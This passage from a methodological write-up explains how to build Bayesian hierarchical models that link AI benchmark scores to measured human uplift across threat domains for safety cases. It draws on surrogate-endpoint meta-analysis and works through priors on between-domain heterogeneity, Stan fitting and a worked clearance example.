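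New tools can break the relation much more severely. In RAND's cyber trial, people using 2025 chatbots almost never completed the harder challenges, even with eight hours. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands by itself, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and the person supervising it needed no knowledge of hacking. A line fitted to the chatbot results would have predicted that novices could not complete these challenges. Restricting the forecast to one model family would not have prevented this error, because two of the chatbots in the original trial were also Claude models.

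Agents don't always make that much difference. In Anthropic's virus trial, Mythos Preview working as an agent averaged 4.0 critical errors, hardly better than the 4.3 of the people it assisted. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), the agent working alone failed to gain a foothold on any machine inside the target network. "Family" can also be hard to define. Participants in that study used Claude Code, Anthropic's software for planning and running commands, with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

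The table therefore needs a column beside model family that records whether people used the model as a chatbot, a chatbot with search, or an agent that acts for them. Successive models from one developer can reasonably share a slope as long as people use them in the same way. When a release adds a new way of working, or a reasoning method that changes which tasks a model can finish, the older rows describe a different kind of help. The analyst should start a new group and let it borrow only weakly from the others until it has at least one anchor study of its own.

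## Writing the model that links proxies to outcomes

Once every study has a proxy score and an outcome on a common scale, an analyst can link the two with a three-level model. The lowest level describes how far a study's result may be from the true outcome. The middle level describes how the true outcome depends on the proxy score within a domain, and the top level describes how much the domains resemble each other.

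### The three levels

For study i in domain j, let yᵢⱼ be the observed outcome, here a log odds ratio. Let sᵢⱼ be its standard error, and let θᵢⱼ be the true outcome, which the study would have found with unlimited participants. Level 1 is

yᵢⱼ ~ Normal(θᵢⱼ, sᵢⱼ²),

which means that the observed outcome comes from a normal distribution centred on the true one. The Los Alamos pilot, with five people in each group, gives an odds ratio of 6 at the first attempt, so y = 1.79 and s = 1.44, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.35 to about 100. The normal distribution is a poor approximation for groups this small, and an analyst who has the raw counts should use a binomial distribution with a logit link instead.

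Level 2 is the proxy-outcome relation:

θᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼ·xᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ, with eᵢⱼ ~ Normal(0, ψ²).

Here xᵢⱼ is the AI model's proxy score, in standard deviations above or below the average of a fixed list of models. The intercept αⱼ is the expected outcome in domain j for a model with an average score, and the slope βⱼ is the change in outcome for each standard deviation of score. The residual eᵢⱼ, which has standard deviation ψ, is the part of the true outcome that the score doesn't predict. It arises because studies differ in their tasks, participants and tools. Recruiting more participants reduces s but not ψ.

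Level 3 connects the domains. Each pair (αⱼ, βⱼ) comes from a bivariate normal distribution, in which

- the intercepts have mean μ₀ and between-domain standard deviation τ₀;
- the slopes have mean μ₁ and between-domain standard deviation τ₁;
- the intercepts and slopes have correlation ρ.

A positive ρ means that domains where an average model helps more also tend to have steeper lines. The value of ρ depends on where the analyst puts the zero of the score scale. If zero is far below every anchor, a steeper line through the same anchors must have a lower intercept, which creates a strong negative correlation. It is therefore best to put zero near the middle of the anchors' scores.

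The model has six shared parameters (μ₀, μ₁, τ₀, τ₁, ρ and ψ) and two more for each domain, or 14 with four domains. The anchor table has only three usable standard errors, so fitting the full model today will mostly return the priors. It is therefore important to know which parameters the data can inform.

### The medical precedent

Medical statisticians have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters to patients. The first two levels come from Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-Analysis for the Evaluation of Potential Surrogate Markers*, who asked whether a drug's effect on CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, predicts its effect on AIDS or death. They had 15 HIV trials, which gave 24 comparisons between treatments. (They write τ for the residual scatter, which is ψ here.)

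They found that each extra 10 cells per cubic millimetre at six months was associated with a hazard of AIDS or death about 9% lower over two years. When they left out each comparison in turn and predicted its result from the rest, the 95% interval contained the observed result every time. But with the precision typical of these trials, a drug had to raise the count by 30 or 40 cells more than its comparator before they could be reasonably sure of any clinical benefit, and few drugs did.

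Daniels and Hughes judge a surrogate by three criteria, each of which has a counterpart for AI models.

| Criterion | Meaning for a drug | Meaning for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept is zero | No effect on the surrogate implies no effect on patients | A model with no relevant ability on the benchmark gives no uplift |
| Slope is not zero | Larger effects on the surrogate go with different effects on patients | Models with higher scores give more (or less) uplift |
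| Residual variance is zero | The surrogate predicts the effect on patients exactly | Two models with the same score give the same uplift |

For an inability argument, the most dangerous failure is a positive intercept. It means that the AI model helps people in ways the benchmark doesn't test, such as with planning, so even the lowest possible score wouldn't show that the model is safe. To check for this, the analyst has to set the zero of the scale at the score of a model with no relevant ability, which on a multiple-choice test is the score from guessing. If this score is x₀ on the standardised scale, the intercept to check is αⱼ + βⱼ·x₀.

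A low score is reassuring only if the slope is positive. The residual variance is unlikely to be exactly zero, but it matters only if ψ is large compared with the distance between the predicted uplift and the harm threshold.

Analysts often check the first two criteria by whether a 95% credible interval contains zero. This works badly with few anchors. A very wide interval for the intercept will almost always contain zero, so the surrogate passes that test only because there is little data. For the same reason, it usually fails the test for the slope. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* (Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) suggests that analysts may not need precise criteria and could look at the predictions instead. That suits a safety case, where the question is how high the uplift could plausibly be.

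The analogy with medicine is imperfect. An HIV trial measures CD4 counts and deaths in the same patients, so the errors in the two effects are correlated, and Daniels and Hughes had to estimate that correlation from patient records. Testers measure a benchmark score on the AI model alone, usually outside the trial. The two errors are therefore independent, which simplifies the statistics, but testers never measure the proxy in the people the trial studies. Daniels and Hughes also warn that a relation found with some drugs can disappear with others that cause harm by a different route. A relation found with chatbots may likewise disappear with agents.

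Papanikos and colleagues add the third level by replacing a single line for all cancer drugs with one line per class of drug. Their classes correspond to threat domains. They draw the intercepts from one common distribution and the slopes from another, which amounts to setting ρ to zero. This simplification is sensible with few domains, because three or four pairs of numbers give little information about a correlation. They also let ψ differ between classes, but most threat domains have too few anchors for that, so an analyst should usually assume one ψ for all of them.

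Papanikos and colleagues tested the model on simulated data from five classes with similar slopes. When each class had 4 to 10 trials, the credible intervals for the slopes were on average about half as wide as those from analysing each class alone, and the typical error also halved. With 16 trials per class, the intervals were only 28% narrower. Borrowing information across classes helped most where data were scarce, but no simulated class had fewer than four trials, and most threat domains do.

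### Adding tasks and model families

Within a domain, studies of the same task should resemble each other more than studies of different tasks. The analyst can add a term uₖ for task k, with its own standard deviation, that shifts the estimates for all studies of that task up or down together. Each task belongs to only one domain, so tasks are nested in domains.

If each task has only one study, the task's effect can't be separated from that study's residual, so the analyst should leave uₖ out and let ψ include it. If a domain has only one task, the task's effect can't be separated from the domain's intercept. Papanikos and colleagues considered a similar extra layer for individual drugs within a class and concluded that it would need a fairly large number of trials per drug and of drugs per class.

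A model family, by contrast, can appear in every domain. Its effect, v_f for family f, is crossed with domain, and the full level 2 becomes

θ = αⱼ + uₖ + v_f + βⱼ·x + e.

A positive v_f means that models from this family give people more help than their scores predict, by the same amount in every domain.

DuMouchel and Harris (1983) built an early model with a similar structure to estimate the risk of human lung cancer from environmental emissions, using experiments on many substances in many species. They estimated both the sampling error within each experiment and an error "of uncertain relevance" between experiments, which reflects how far a result from one may fail to apply to another. The between-domain standard deviations play a similar role here.

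Crossed effects are only useful if the studies cross. Suppose the biology studies all used models from family A, and the cyber studies all used models from family B. At the same proxy score, the average outcome is 0.4 in biology and 1.4 in cyber. The data then say only that

α(biology) + v(A) = 0.4 and α(cyber) + v(B) = 1.4.

Adding any number to α(biology) and subtracting it from v(A) gives exactly the same fit. More studies of the same kind would estimate the two sums more precisely, but they would not separate the terms in each sum.

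This matters as soon as someone asks about a family A model in cyber. If the domains cause the whole gap, the answer is 1.4. If the families cause it, the answer is 0.4. On the odds scale, the answers are 4.1 and 1.5. The hierarchical model will nevertheless give a single prediction. If the between-domain standard deviation is τ₀ and the between-family one is ω, the prediction is

w·1.4 + (1 − w)·0.4, where w = τ₀²/(τ₀² + ω²).

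The studies can inform the sum τ₀² + ω², because it determines how far apart the groups are, but they can't inform w, so the split comes entirely from the priors. A reviewer who sees a precise prediction for an untested combination of family and domain should ask what value of w produced it.

One study of a family A model in cyber would let the model separate the two effects, though sampling error and residual scatter would remain. Comparing it with the family B studies in cyber would give the difference between the families, and comparing it with the family A studies in biology would give the difference between the domains. To check a larger table, an analyst can draw a dot for each domain and each family, then draw a line from a domain to a family wherever a study tested that family in that domain. The model can separate the effects only if the lines connect all the dots into one network.

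The existing anchors only just pass this test. Amazon's study of its own model links the four CBRN domains, and both it and Anthropic's trials of Claude models cover biology. But the two companies used different tasks, graders and scales in biology, so the difference between their results doesn't reflect only the difference between the model families. RAND's cyber trial included Claude models, but the published result combines them with other chatbots.

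### What one anchor can identify

A domain with one anchor gives information only about the sum αⱼ + βⱼ·x, where x is the score of the AI model in that study. Suppose a study of a model with x = 1 finds a log odds ratio of 1. This result fits an intercept of 1 with a slope of 0, an intercept of 0 with a slope of 1, or an intercept of −1 with a slope of 2. For a stronger model with x = 3, those lines predict log odds ratios of 1, 3 and 5, or odds ratios of about 3, 20 and 148.

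The hierarchical model chooses among such lines with what it has learned elsewhere. If we treat the shared parameters as known, the estimated slope is

μ₁ + K·(y − μ₀ − μ₁·x), where K = (ρτ₀τ₁ + τ₁²x) / (τ₀² + 2ρτ₀τ₁x + τ₁²x² + ψ² + s²).

The term in brackets is the gap between the study's result and what the other domains led us to expect. K sets how much of that gap is attributed to the slope, and the rest is attributed to the intercept, the residual and sampling error. If the anchor is at x = 0 and ρ is zero, K is zero and the slope estimate comes entirely from the other domains.

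This example uses τ₀ = 0.8, τ₁ = 0.5, ψ = 0.3 and ρ = 0, and a small study with s = 0.6. The table gives standard deviations on the log odds scale for a domain's slope and for the height of its line at two scores.

| Anchors in the domain | Slope | Line at x = 1 | Line at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.70 |
| One small study at x = 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.20 |
| One study at x = 1 with unlimited participants | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
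| Two small studies, at x = 1 and x = 3 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

One small study greatly improves the estimate at its own score, but reduces the uncertainty about the slope by only a tenth. Adding participants to that study, even without limit, hardly reduces it further. A second small study at a different score reduces it much more, and also gives a better prediction for the stronger model than a single study of any size. The 95% interval for the odds ratio at x = 3 extends by a factor of about 11 either side of the estimate with one small study, and about 3 with two. A developer with money for more participants should therefore consider spending it on a study of a second AI model with a well-separated score.

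The correlation ρ also affects how an analyst should read a single surprising result. If the small study at x = 1 comes out one unit higher than expected, the estimated slope rises by 0.19 when ρ is zero, by 0.26 when ρ is 0.5, and by only 0.05 when ρ is −0.5. An analyst can't distinguish these values of ρ with only a handful of domains, so the prior determines how far one alarming study raises the forecast for the next model.

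### What remains unknown with no anchor

For a domain with no anchor, consider first an AI model with an average score, so that only the intercept matters. The new domain's intercept is the common mean μ₀ plus the domain's own departure from it, which has variance τ₀². Studies elsewhere help to estimate μ₀, but they contain no information about this domain's departure. The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

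variance of the new domain's intercept = variance of the estimate of μ₀ + τ₀².

The first term can shrink, but the second can't, however many studies other domains have. And the first term doesn't shrink to zero either if the number of domains stays fixed. With J domains and n equally precise studies in each, all at x = 0, it is

(τ₀² + (ψ² + s²)/n) / J.

As n grows, this approaches τ₀²/J, because even if we knew three domains perfectly, they would still be only a sample of three from the distribution of domains. The total variance therefore can't fall below τ₀²(1 + 1/J).

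With the values from the example and three studied domains, one small study in each gives a standard deviation of 1.00 for the unstudied domain. A thousand studies in each would reduce it only to 0.92, but one small study in the unstudied domain would then reduce it to 0.54. These figures treat τ₀ as known, but in practice it is uncertain, which makes the prediction even less certain.

The uncertainty is larger for an AI model with a high score, because the new domain's slope is unknown too. At score x, the second term becomes τ₀² + 2ρτ₀τ₁x + τ₁²x². In the example, that is 0.64 for an average AI model and 2.89 for one with x = 3, and the unknown slope accounts for more than three-quarters of the larger figure. The hierarchical model is therefore least informative about the highest-scoring AI models in domains with the fewest validation studies. Predicting the outcome for a particular AI model,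 which a safety case requires, adds ψ² as well.

### Evidence from benchmarks

Hierarchical models have already worked well on proxy data. In one example from HiBayES, AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions gives about 78% because most of them were about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to reflect how different they were.

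The HiBayES team has since compared the approach with alternatives in *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper at the 2026 ICML workshop *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems*. Methods that ignored the grouping of questions gave biased estimates and could produce differences between AI models that weren't real. The strongest alternative, the cluster bootstrap, accounts for the grouping by repeatedly resampling whole groups of questions, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On a benchmark for agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

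Companies are taking up related methods. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026), written at Microsoft, separates random variation across an agent's repeated attempts at one task from real differences between tasks.

All this work improves the estimate of x, but none of it includes an outcome in people, so it can't show that β is positive, that ψ is small or that the lines are similar across domains. HiBayES can estimate how much an AI model's scores differ between domains, but τ₀ and τ₁ describe how much the relation between scores and harm differs. That relation could be completely different in two domains with nearly identical scores. A badly chosen prior is also a bigger problem when linking scores to harm, because three anchor studies usually can't outweigh it the way thousands of questions can.

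Daniels and Hughes use the HIV trials to predict the effect on AIDS or death of a drug that raises the CD4 count by 20 cells. Under one of their priors, the 95% interval for the log hazard ratio runs from −0.51 to 0.14 if the standard error of that 20 is 15 cells, and from −0.36 to 0.01 if the 20 is exact. Knowing the CD4 effect exactly therefore removes less than half of the interval's width, and the rest comes from the relation between CD4 count and the clinical outcome. An analyst can include error in a benchmark score by treating the true score as another unknown, as *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints* describes.

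### Fitting the model

An analyst can write the whole model in Stan, a free programming language for Bayesian statistics. The Stan Development Team's *Stan User's Guide* has sections on hierarchical regression and on priors for correlated intercepts and slopes. For people who work in R, the package brms writes the Stan program from a single formula:

`y | se(s, sigma = TRUE) ~ x + (x | domain) + (1 | domain:task) + (1 | family)`

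The term `(x | domain)` gives each domain its own intercept and slope, with a correlation between them. The setting `sigma = TRUE` is easy to forget, but without it brms leaves ψ out of the model, which assumes that the proxy predicts the outcome perfectly apart from the other terms in the formula. HiBayES runs in Python, but its published examples all model benchmark scores, so an analyst would have to write the part that handles anchor outcomes.

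These programs draw thousands of samples from the posterior, which can be difficult when a model has few groups. The domains' intercepts can vary widely when τ₀ is large but must all be almost equal to μ₀ when it is close to zero, so the plausible combinations of τ₀ and the intercepts form a funnel with a wide mouth and a very narrow neck. The sampler needs long steps to explore the mouth and short ones to enter the neck, and no single step size suits both. With only three or four domains, the data rarely rule out a small τ₀, so the neck contains a meaningful share of the probability. A sampler that can't enter it will overstate how much the domains differ.

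Stan reports a "divergence" when its simulated path through the funnel breaks down numerically. Stan's developers use a well-known example that pools results from eight schools to show that divergences can reveal the bias before any other diagnostic does.

The usual remedy is to rewrite level 3 in a non-centred form. Instead of sampling αⱼ and βⱼ directly, the program samples two independent standard normal variables, aⱼ and bⱼ, and calculates

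αⱼ = μ₀ + τ₀·aⱼ and βⱼ = μ₁ + τ₁·(ρ·aⱼ + √(1 − ρ²)·bⱼ).

The statistical model is the same, but the prior spread of aⱼ and bⱼ no longer depends on τ₀ and τ₁, so the funnel largely disappears when the data are weak. In *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models*, Betancourt and Girolami (2013) compared the two forms on a model with ten groups, and the non-centred form became the more efficient of the two as the data became sparser.

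Anyone who adapts code from HiBayES should check which form it uses. In the example with one AI model and two domains, AISI rewrites only the overall mean and samples the domain values directly, which is fine with more than a thousand questions per domain. In the example that compares two AI models, every level is non-centred, which makes it the better template for anchor studies. AISI recommends running four independent chains and checking that they agree and have almost no divergences. These checks detect errors in the computation, but a model that wrongly treats the domains as alike can still pass them.

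The non-centred form can be inefficient for a group with a lot of data. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026) notes that real datasets are seldom balanced and may need a mixture, with the direct form for groups that have plenty of data and the non-centred form for the rest. If biology comes to have a dozen precise anchors while the other domains have one or none, the analyst may need to use the direct form for biology. No domain has enough data to justify that yet, so the non-centred form is the sensible default for all of them.

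## Setting the prior on how much domains differ

Before a program can fit this model, the analyst has to give every parameter a prior. The most important is the prior for τ, the between-domain standard deviation, because it decides how much the domains borrow from each other. At any single proxy score, the separate standard deviations for intercepts and slopes combine into one τ. At the score of a new AI model that a developer wants to release, for example, τ is the standard deviation of the domains' expected log risk ratios. (The arithmetic is the same for log odds ratios, but risk ratios are easier to compare with a harm threshold such as "threefold uplift".)

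### Why the data say little about τ

Each domain supplies only one observation of how domains vary, however many people took part in its studies. *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model* (Chu and Yuan, 2018) makes this point about basket trials, which test one drug on several types of cancer that share a mutation. They typically cover 3 to 10 cancer types, and recruiting more patients doesn't add any types. In the paper's simulations, a standard hierarchical model could raise the false positive rate from the intended 10% to over 50%. A false positive here means that an ineffective drug looks effective against some cancer, which corresponds to a false clearance in a safety case.

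Suppose four domains each had a study with unlimited participants, so that we knew their true log risk ratios, and the standard deviation of the four numbers was 0.3. If the domains come from a normal distribution, the usual 95% interval for τ runs from 0.17 to 1.12. With three domains it would run from 0.16 to 1.89, and with five from 0.18 to 0.86. At the low end of these intervals, a study in one domain is almost as good as a study in another, but at the high end it is nearly useless outside its own domain. Real anchor studies also have sampling error, which usually brings the lower end of the interval down to zero.

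The prior's influence shrinks slowly as studies accumulate. In *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025), replacing a very wide prior with a narrow one cut the width of the interval for the average effect by 18.4% in a set of 9 cancer trials and by 5.4% in a set of 54 trials of the drug rosiglitazone. With only three to five threat domains, the posterior for τ can look much like the prior. An analyst who chooses a prior concentrated near zero is then assuming that results transfer across domains, and the narrow intervals result from that assumption.

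### Priors that only look neutral

Many analysts would prefer a noninformative prior for τ, but *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows that one is hard to construct. A prior that is uniform on the logarithm of τ, for example, puts infinite weight near zero. The data can't remove that weight because they can never rule out τ = 0; even quite different study results could come from identical domains plus sampling error. The posterior therefore also puts infinite weight near zero, and the result is complete pooling whatever the studies found.

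The inverse-gamma prior on τ² has a similar problem. Analysts liked it because it simplifies the computation, and they usually set both of its parameters to the same small number, such as 0.001, hoping to make it uninformative. Gelman tried this on the eight-schools data, which measure the effects of coaching programmes on university admissions test scores, and the posterior for τ followed the prior's sharp peak near zero. No small number is safe, because the prior approaches the one that forces complete pooling as the number shrinks. This makes it a bad default for an inability argument, since the setting that looks least informative pools the domains most strongly.

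Later work mostly agrees. Polson and Scott argue in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* (2012) that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default prior. The simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found less bias in the estimated standard deviation under half-t priors, the family that includes the half-Cauchy, in most cases. But inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals that contained the true value about as often. *Bayesian Methods for Meta-Analyses of Binary Outcomes* adds that inverse-gamma priors can make the computation more stable when data are sparse, though their settings may substantially affect the results.

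A uniform prior on τ itself errs in the other direction. Gelman recommends it as a starting point when there are at least five groups. With one or two groups, it leads to an infinite estimate of τ, so the model does no pooling. With three groups the estimate is finite, but when Gelman kept only the first three schools, the posterior had a long tail of values too high to be reasonable. Papanikos and colleagues gave the spreads of their intercepts and slopes half-normal priors wide enough to let the data dominate. With three or four threat domains, such priors would behave much like a uniform prior.

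For the three schools, Gelman switched to a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points. Its density is high over the plausible range and then declines slowly, so strong data can still outweigh it. The half-normal, which is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero, declines much faster. With a scale of 0.5, it puts 95% of its probability on values of τ below 0.98, whereas the half-Cauchy with the same scale puts 95% below 6.4. A τ of 6 is implausible because it would mean that the same AI model typically multiplies people's success about 300 times as much in one domain as in another.

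*Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (Friede, Röver and colleagues, 2016) recommends half-normal priors with a scale of 0.5 or 1.0 for log odds ratios when there are few studies. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) suggests 0.5 for many applications and 1.0 if very large differences are possible. The scale deserves more thought than the shape, because priors of different shapes but the same median gave similar results in the sensitivity analyses in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020).

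### Asking an expert about τ

An expert on chemical weapons may have a view on how different two domains could be, even if they can't say whether τ is closer to 0.2 or 0.5. The difference between two domains' log risk ratios has a standard deviation of √2·τ. The larger risk ratio divided by the smaller has a median of e^(0.95τ), and it exceeds e^(2.77τ) for one pair of domains in 20.

| τ | Typical factor between two domains' risk ratios | Factor that one pair in 20 exceeds |
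|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.6 | 16 |
| 2.0 | 6.7 | 256 |

Medical researchers also use ratios to explain their priors. *Fluoride Varnish in a Changing Preventive Environment* (2025) justifies a half-normal prior with scale 0.5 by noting that about 95% of true effects lie within a factor of 1.63 of the average at τ = 0.25, and within a factor of 2.66 at τ = 0.5. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* describes each of five priors by the ratio to expect between two trials' odds ratios, which ranges from 1 to 23 across the priors.

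A prior spreads its probability over many values of τ, so the best question covers all of them. The analyst could ask an expert, "If you picked two threat domains at random, how likely is it that an AI model's risk ratio would be more than three times as high in one as in the other?" The probability is less than 1% under a half-normal prior with scale 0.2, about 10% with scale 0.5, and 28% with scale 1.0. If the expert says "maybe one in ten", the analyst would set the scale to 0.5.

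The analyst can also work backwards from a range of plausible effects. Röver and colleagues describe a breast cancer screening study in which the researchers thought a true effect less than half or more than double the average would be extreme. A 95% range from half to double the average corresponds to τ = 0.35. The researchers therefore chose a half-normal prior with scale 0.18, which puts 95% of its probability below 0.35.

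τ can also be translated into a number of participants. The standard error of a log odds ratio is at least 4/√n for a study of n people. Röver and colleagues use this to calculate the most evidence the other groups could supply, even with infinitely many enormous studies, which is equivalent to (4/τ)² participants. At τ = 0.2 the limit is 400 people, more than twice the size of any single-domain trial in the anchor table. At τ = 0.5 it is 64, and at τ = 1 it is 16. A reviewer considering τ = 0.2 can ask whether studies in biology and cyber could really be as informative about radiological uplift as a 400-person radiological trial.

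Slopes need the same check, at the proxy score that matters. Röver and colleagues combined studies of how a measure of heart function predicts death. They judged a scale of 0.5 reasonable for a 20-point difference in that measure, but the published slopes were per 5 points, so they divided the scale by four. An analyst could easily skip this step and set both τ₀ and τ₁ to 0.5, with no correlation, on a proxy scale measured in standard deviations. For an AI model three standard deviations above average, the combined τ would be √(0.5² + 3² × 0.5²) = 1.58. One in 20 pairs of domains would then have odds ratios that differ more than 80-fold, which the analyst probably didn't mean to assume.

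### Priors from past meta-analyses

Medicine has thousands of meta-analyses, so statisticians can measure how much studies of the same question usually differ. They treat the τ of each past meta-analysis as a draw from a distribution such as a half-normal, estimate its scale, and use the result as the prior for the next meta-analysis. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) suggests that a half-normal may work well.

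*Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity and simple methods for their application* (Turner, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) derived separate priors for 80 combinations of outcome and treatment from 14,886 meta-analyses in the Cochrane database of medical reviews. The between-study variance was about eight times as high for pain as for death from any cause, probably in part because pain is subjective. An uplift study in which experts grade attack plans is closer to the pain trials in this respect.

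Panaro, Röver and Friede (2026) derived the newest set of priors from more than 3,000 Cochrane meta-analyses in *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis*. Their prior for log risk ratios is half-normal with scale 0.2. IQWiG, the German agency that assesses medical treatments, has a corresponding prior with scale 0.1 because it combines studies under stricter criteria. Panaro and colleagues warn that anyone using such priors must consider the context they came from.

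That warning rules out copying either number into a safety case. A medical meta-analysis combines trials of similar treatments for the same condition, whereas biology and cyber are more like two different diseases. The few data on AI uplift also point to larger differences. In the computer-based biology study, AI models multiplied novices' accuracy by 5.4 on virology troubleshooting and by 4.0 on the test about human pathogens, but by 0.9 on the long virology design task. That is a sixfold gap between tasks in one domain. Some of it is chance, and the design task was unusual because everyone had the key paper. Averages over whole domains should also vary less than single tasks, although most anchor studies test only a task or two. Still, a half-normal prior with scale 0.2 puts the chance of a sixfold gap between two domains at about 1 in 2,000, which looks far too confident.

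*The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) addresses a similar problem in genetics. A given pair of gene regulator and DNA variant rarely has its own earlier meta-analyses, so the paper builds the prior from many other pairs of the same kind. The equivalent for AI would be a collection of uplift studies that each used one design in several domains. Amazon's is the only such study in the anchor table, so for now the prior has to come mainly from expert judgment. A half-normal with scale 0.5 is a reasonable starting point, and anyone who wants a smaller scale should explain why the domains are so alike.

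### A worked example with five domains

In this invented example, a developer has one anchor study in each of four domains, A to D, and none in a fifth, E. At the new model's proxy score, the log risk ratios (standard errors in brackets) are 0.30 (0.20) in A, 0.20 (0.25) in B, 0.40 (0.30) in C and 0.90 (0.60) in D, which correspond to risk ratios of 1.3, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.5. The harm threshold is a threefold uplift, or 1.10 on the log scale. The developer will clear a domain if its one-sided 95% upper bound, the value that the true risk ratio has a 5% chance of exceeding, is below 3.

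The formula that Friede and colleagues give for the common mean weights each study by 1/(s² + τ²). With τ = 0.2, the weights are 12.5, 9.8, 7.7 and 2.5, which add up to 32.4. The weighted mean of the four log risk ratios is then 0.340, with a standard error of 1/√32.4 = 0.176.

D's own study has a weight of w = 0.04/(0.04 + 0.36) = 0.1 in D's estimate. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.340 = 0.396. Its variance has two parts. The first, w·s² = 0.036, is what would remain if we knew the common mean exactly. The second, (1 − w)² × 0.176² = 0.025, allows for the error in the common mean. Together they give a standard deviation of 0.247. The upper bound is 0.396 + 1.645 × 0.247 = 0.802 on the log scale, or a risk ratio of 2.2.

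For E, the estimate is the common mean of 0.340 and the variance is 0.176² + 0.2² = 0.071, so the upper bound is again 2.2. Repeating the calculation for other values of τ gives this table.

| τ | Weight on D's own study | Estimate for D | Upper bound for D | Upper bound for E | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete pooling) | 0% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | Both cleared |
| 0.2 | 10% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Both cleared |
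| 0.5 | 41% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 | Neither cleared |
| 1.0 | 74% | 2.2 | 5.2 | 9.8 | Neither cleared |
| No pooling | 100% | 2.5 | 6.6 | None | Neither cleared |

The verdict on both domains changes at a τ of about 0.37. In terms of the expert's question, we can clear D at a fixed τ only if we believe that fewer than one in 20 pairs of domains differ by more than a factor of 2.8.

The four studies can't show whether that belief is right. Their results are about three times as probable if τ is 0.2 as if it is 0.5, which is weak evidence. A reviewer who started by thinking 0.5 was three times as plausible as 0.2 would end up undecided between them. The studies are stronger evidence against very large differences, since their results are about 14 times as probable if τ is 0.2 as if it is 1.0.

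At τ = 0.2, the worrying result in D makes almost no difference. D's study found a 2.5-fold uplift, yet D gets the same bound as E, which nobody has studied. If we treat the common mean as known, D's own data carry half the weight in its estimate when their variance equals τ² = 0.04. The combined variance of n studies like the present one is 0.36/n, so D would need nine studies. At τ = 0.5, two would be more than enough. Anchor studies cost so much that no domain is likely to get nine soon, so setting τ to 0.2 effectively means deciding in advance that D's own evidence will not count for much.

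Röver and colleagues point out that overestimating τ is often less harmful than underestimating it, because a larger τ widens the intervals. That is true for D and E, but it can fail for a domain whose own study is reassuring when the others are alarming. With a large τ, the other studies have less influence on that domain's estimate, so the analysis could clear a domain that more pooling would have flagged.

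### Averaging over τ instead of estimating it

A common shortcut is to estimate τ from the data and treat the estimate as exact. The standard calculation starts from Q, the sum of the studies' squared distances from their weighted mean, with each distance measured in standard errors. If the domains were identical, Q would average 3 with four studies. Here it is 1.2, so the results differ less than we would expect from chance alone, and the estimate of τ is zero. A more elaborate method, restricted maximum likelihood, also gives zero.

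With τ at zero, the bound for both D and E is 1.7, and the calculated chance that either exceeds a threefold uplift is less than one in 100 million. E, which nobody has studied, gets the same interval as A, which has the most precise study. Chu and Yuan's remedy would have the same problem. It replaces the prior with a rule that borrows less when a chi-squared statistic shows larger differences between groups, but four small studies can agree by luck even when the domains differ.

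Estimates of τ are often zero even when the groups really do differ. Friede and colleagues simulated three small trials with a true τ of 0.75, and three standard methods estimated zero in 45% to 52% of runs. With six trials and a true τ of 0.5, they did so in 26% to 33%. For the average effect, intervals that ignored the uncertainty in τ were only slightly too narrow, containing the true average in about 92% of runs instead of 95%. Intervals based on a half-normal prior with scale 0.5 contained it in 94%. The error matters much more in a safety case, which needs a bound for a particular domain, because an estimate of zero removes the τ² term from an unstudied domain's variance.

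Turner and colleagues reanalysed patient dropout in four trials of ear acupuncture for cocaine dependence. The estimate of τ² was zero, but its 95% interval ran up to 4.12. With τ² fixed at zero, the interval for the average odds ratio was 0.78 to 1.55. When they averaged over τ with a prior from similar meta-analyses, it widened to 0.71 to 1.94.

Averaging means calculating the chance of exceeding the threshold at every value of τ and weighting each result by how plausible that τ is, given the prior and the data. In the worked example, the chance that D exceeds a threefold uplift is almost zero at τ = 0, 0.2% at 0.2, 12% at 0.5 and 27% at 1.0. Using a single best estimate leaves out the larger values of τ, which account for nearly all the risk. The next table shows the averaged results, all with a uniform prior on the common mean.

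| Prior for τ | Upper bound for D | Upper bound for E | Chance that D exceeds threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (τ fixed at its estimate of 0) | 1.7 | 1.7 | Practically nil |
| Half-normal, scale 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | Under 1% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | About 2.5% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | About 2.5% |
| Half-normal, scale 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4% |
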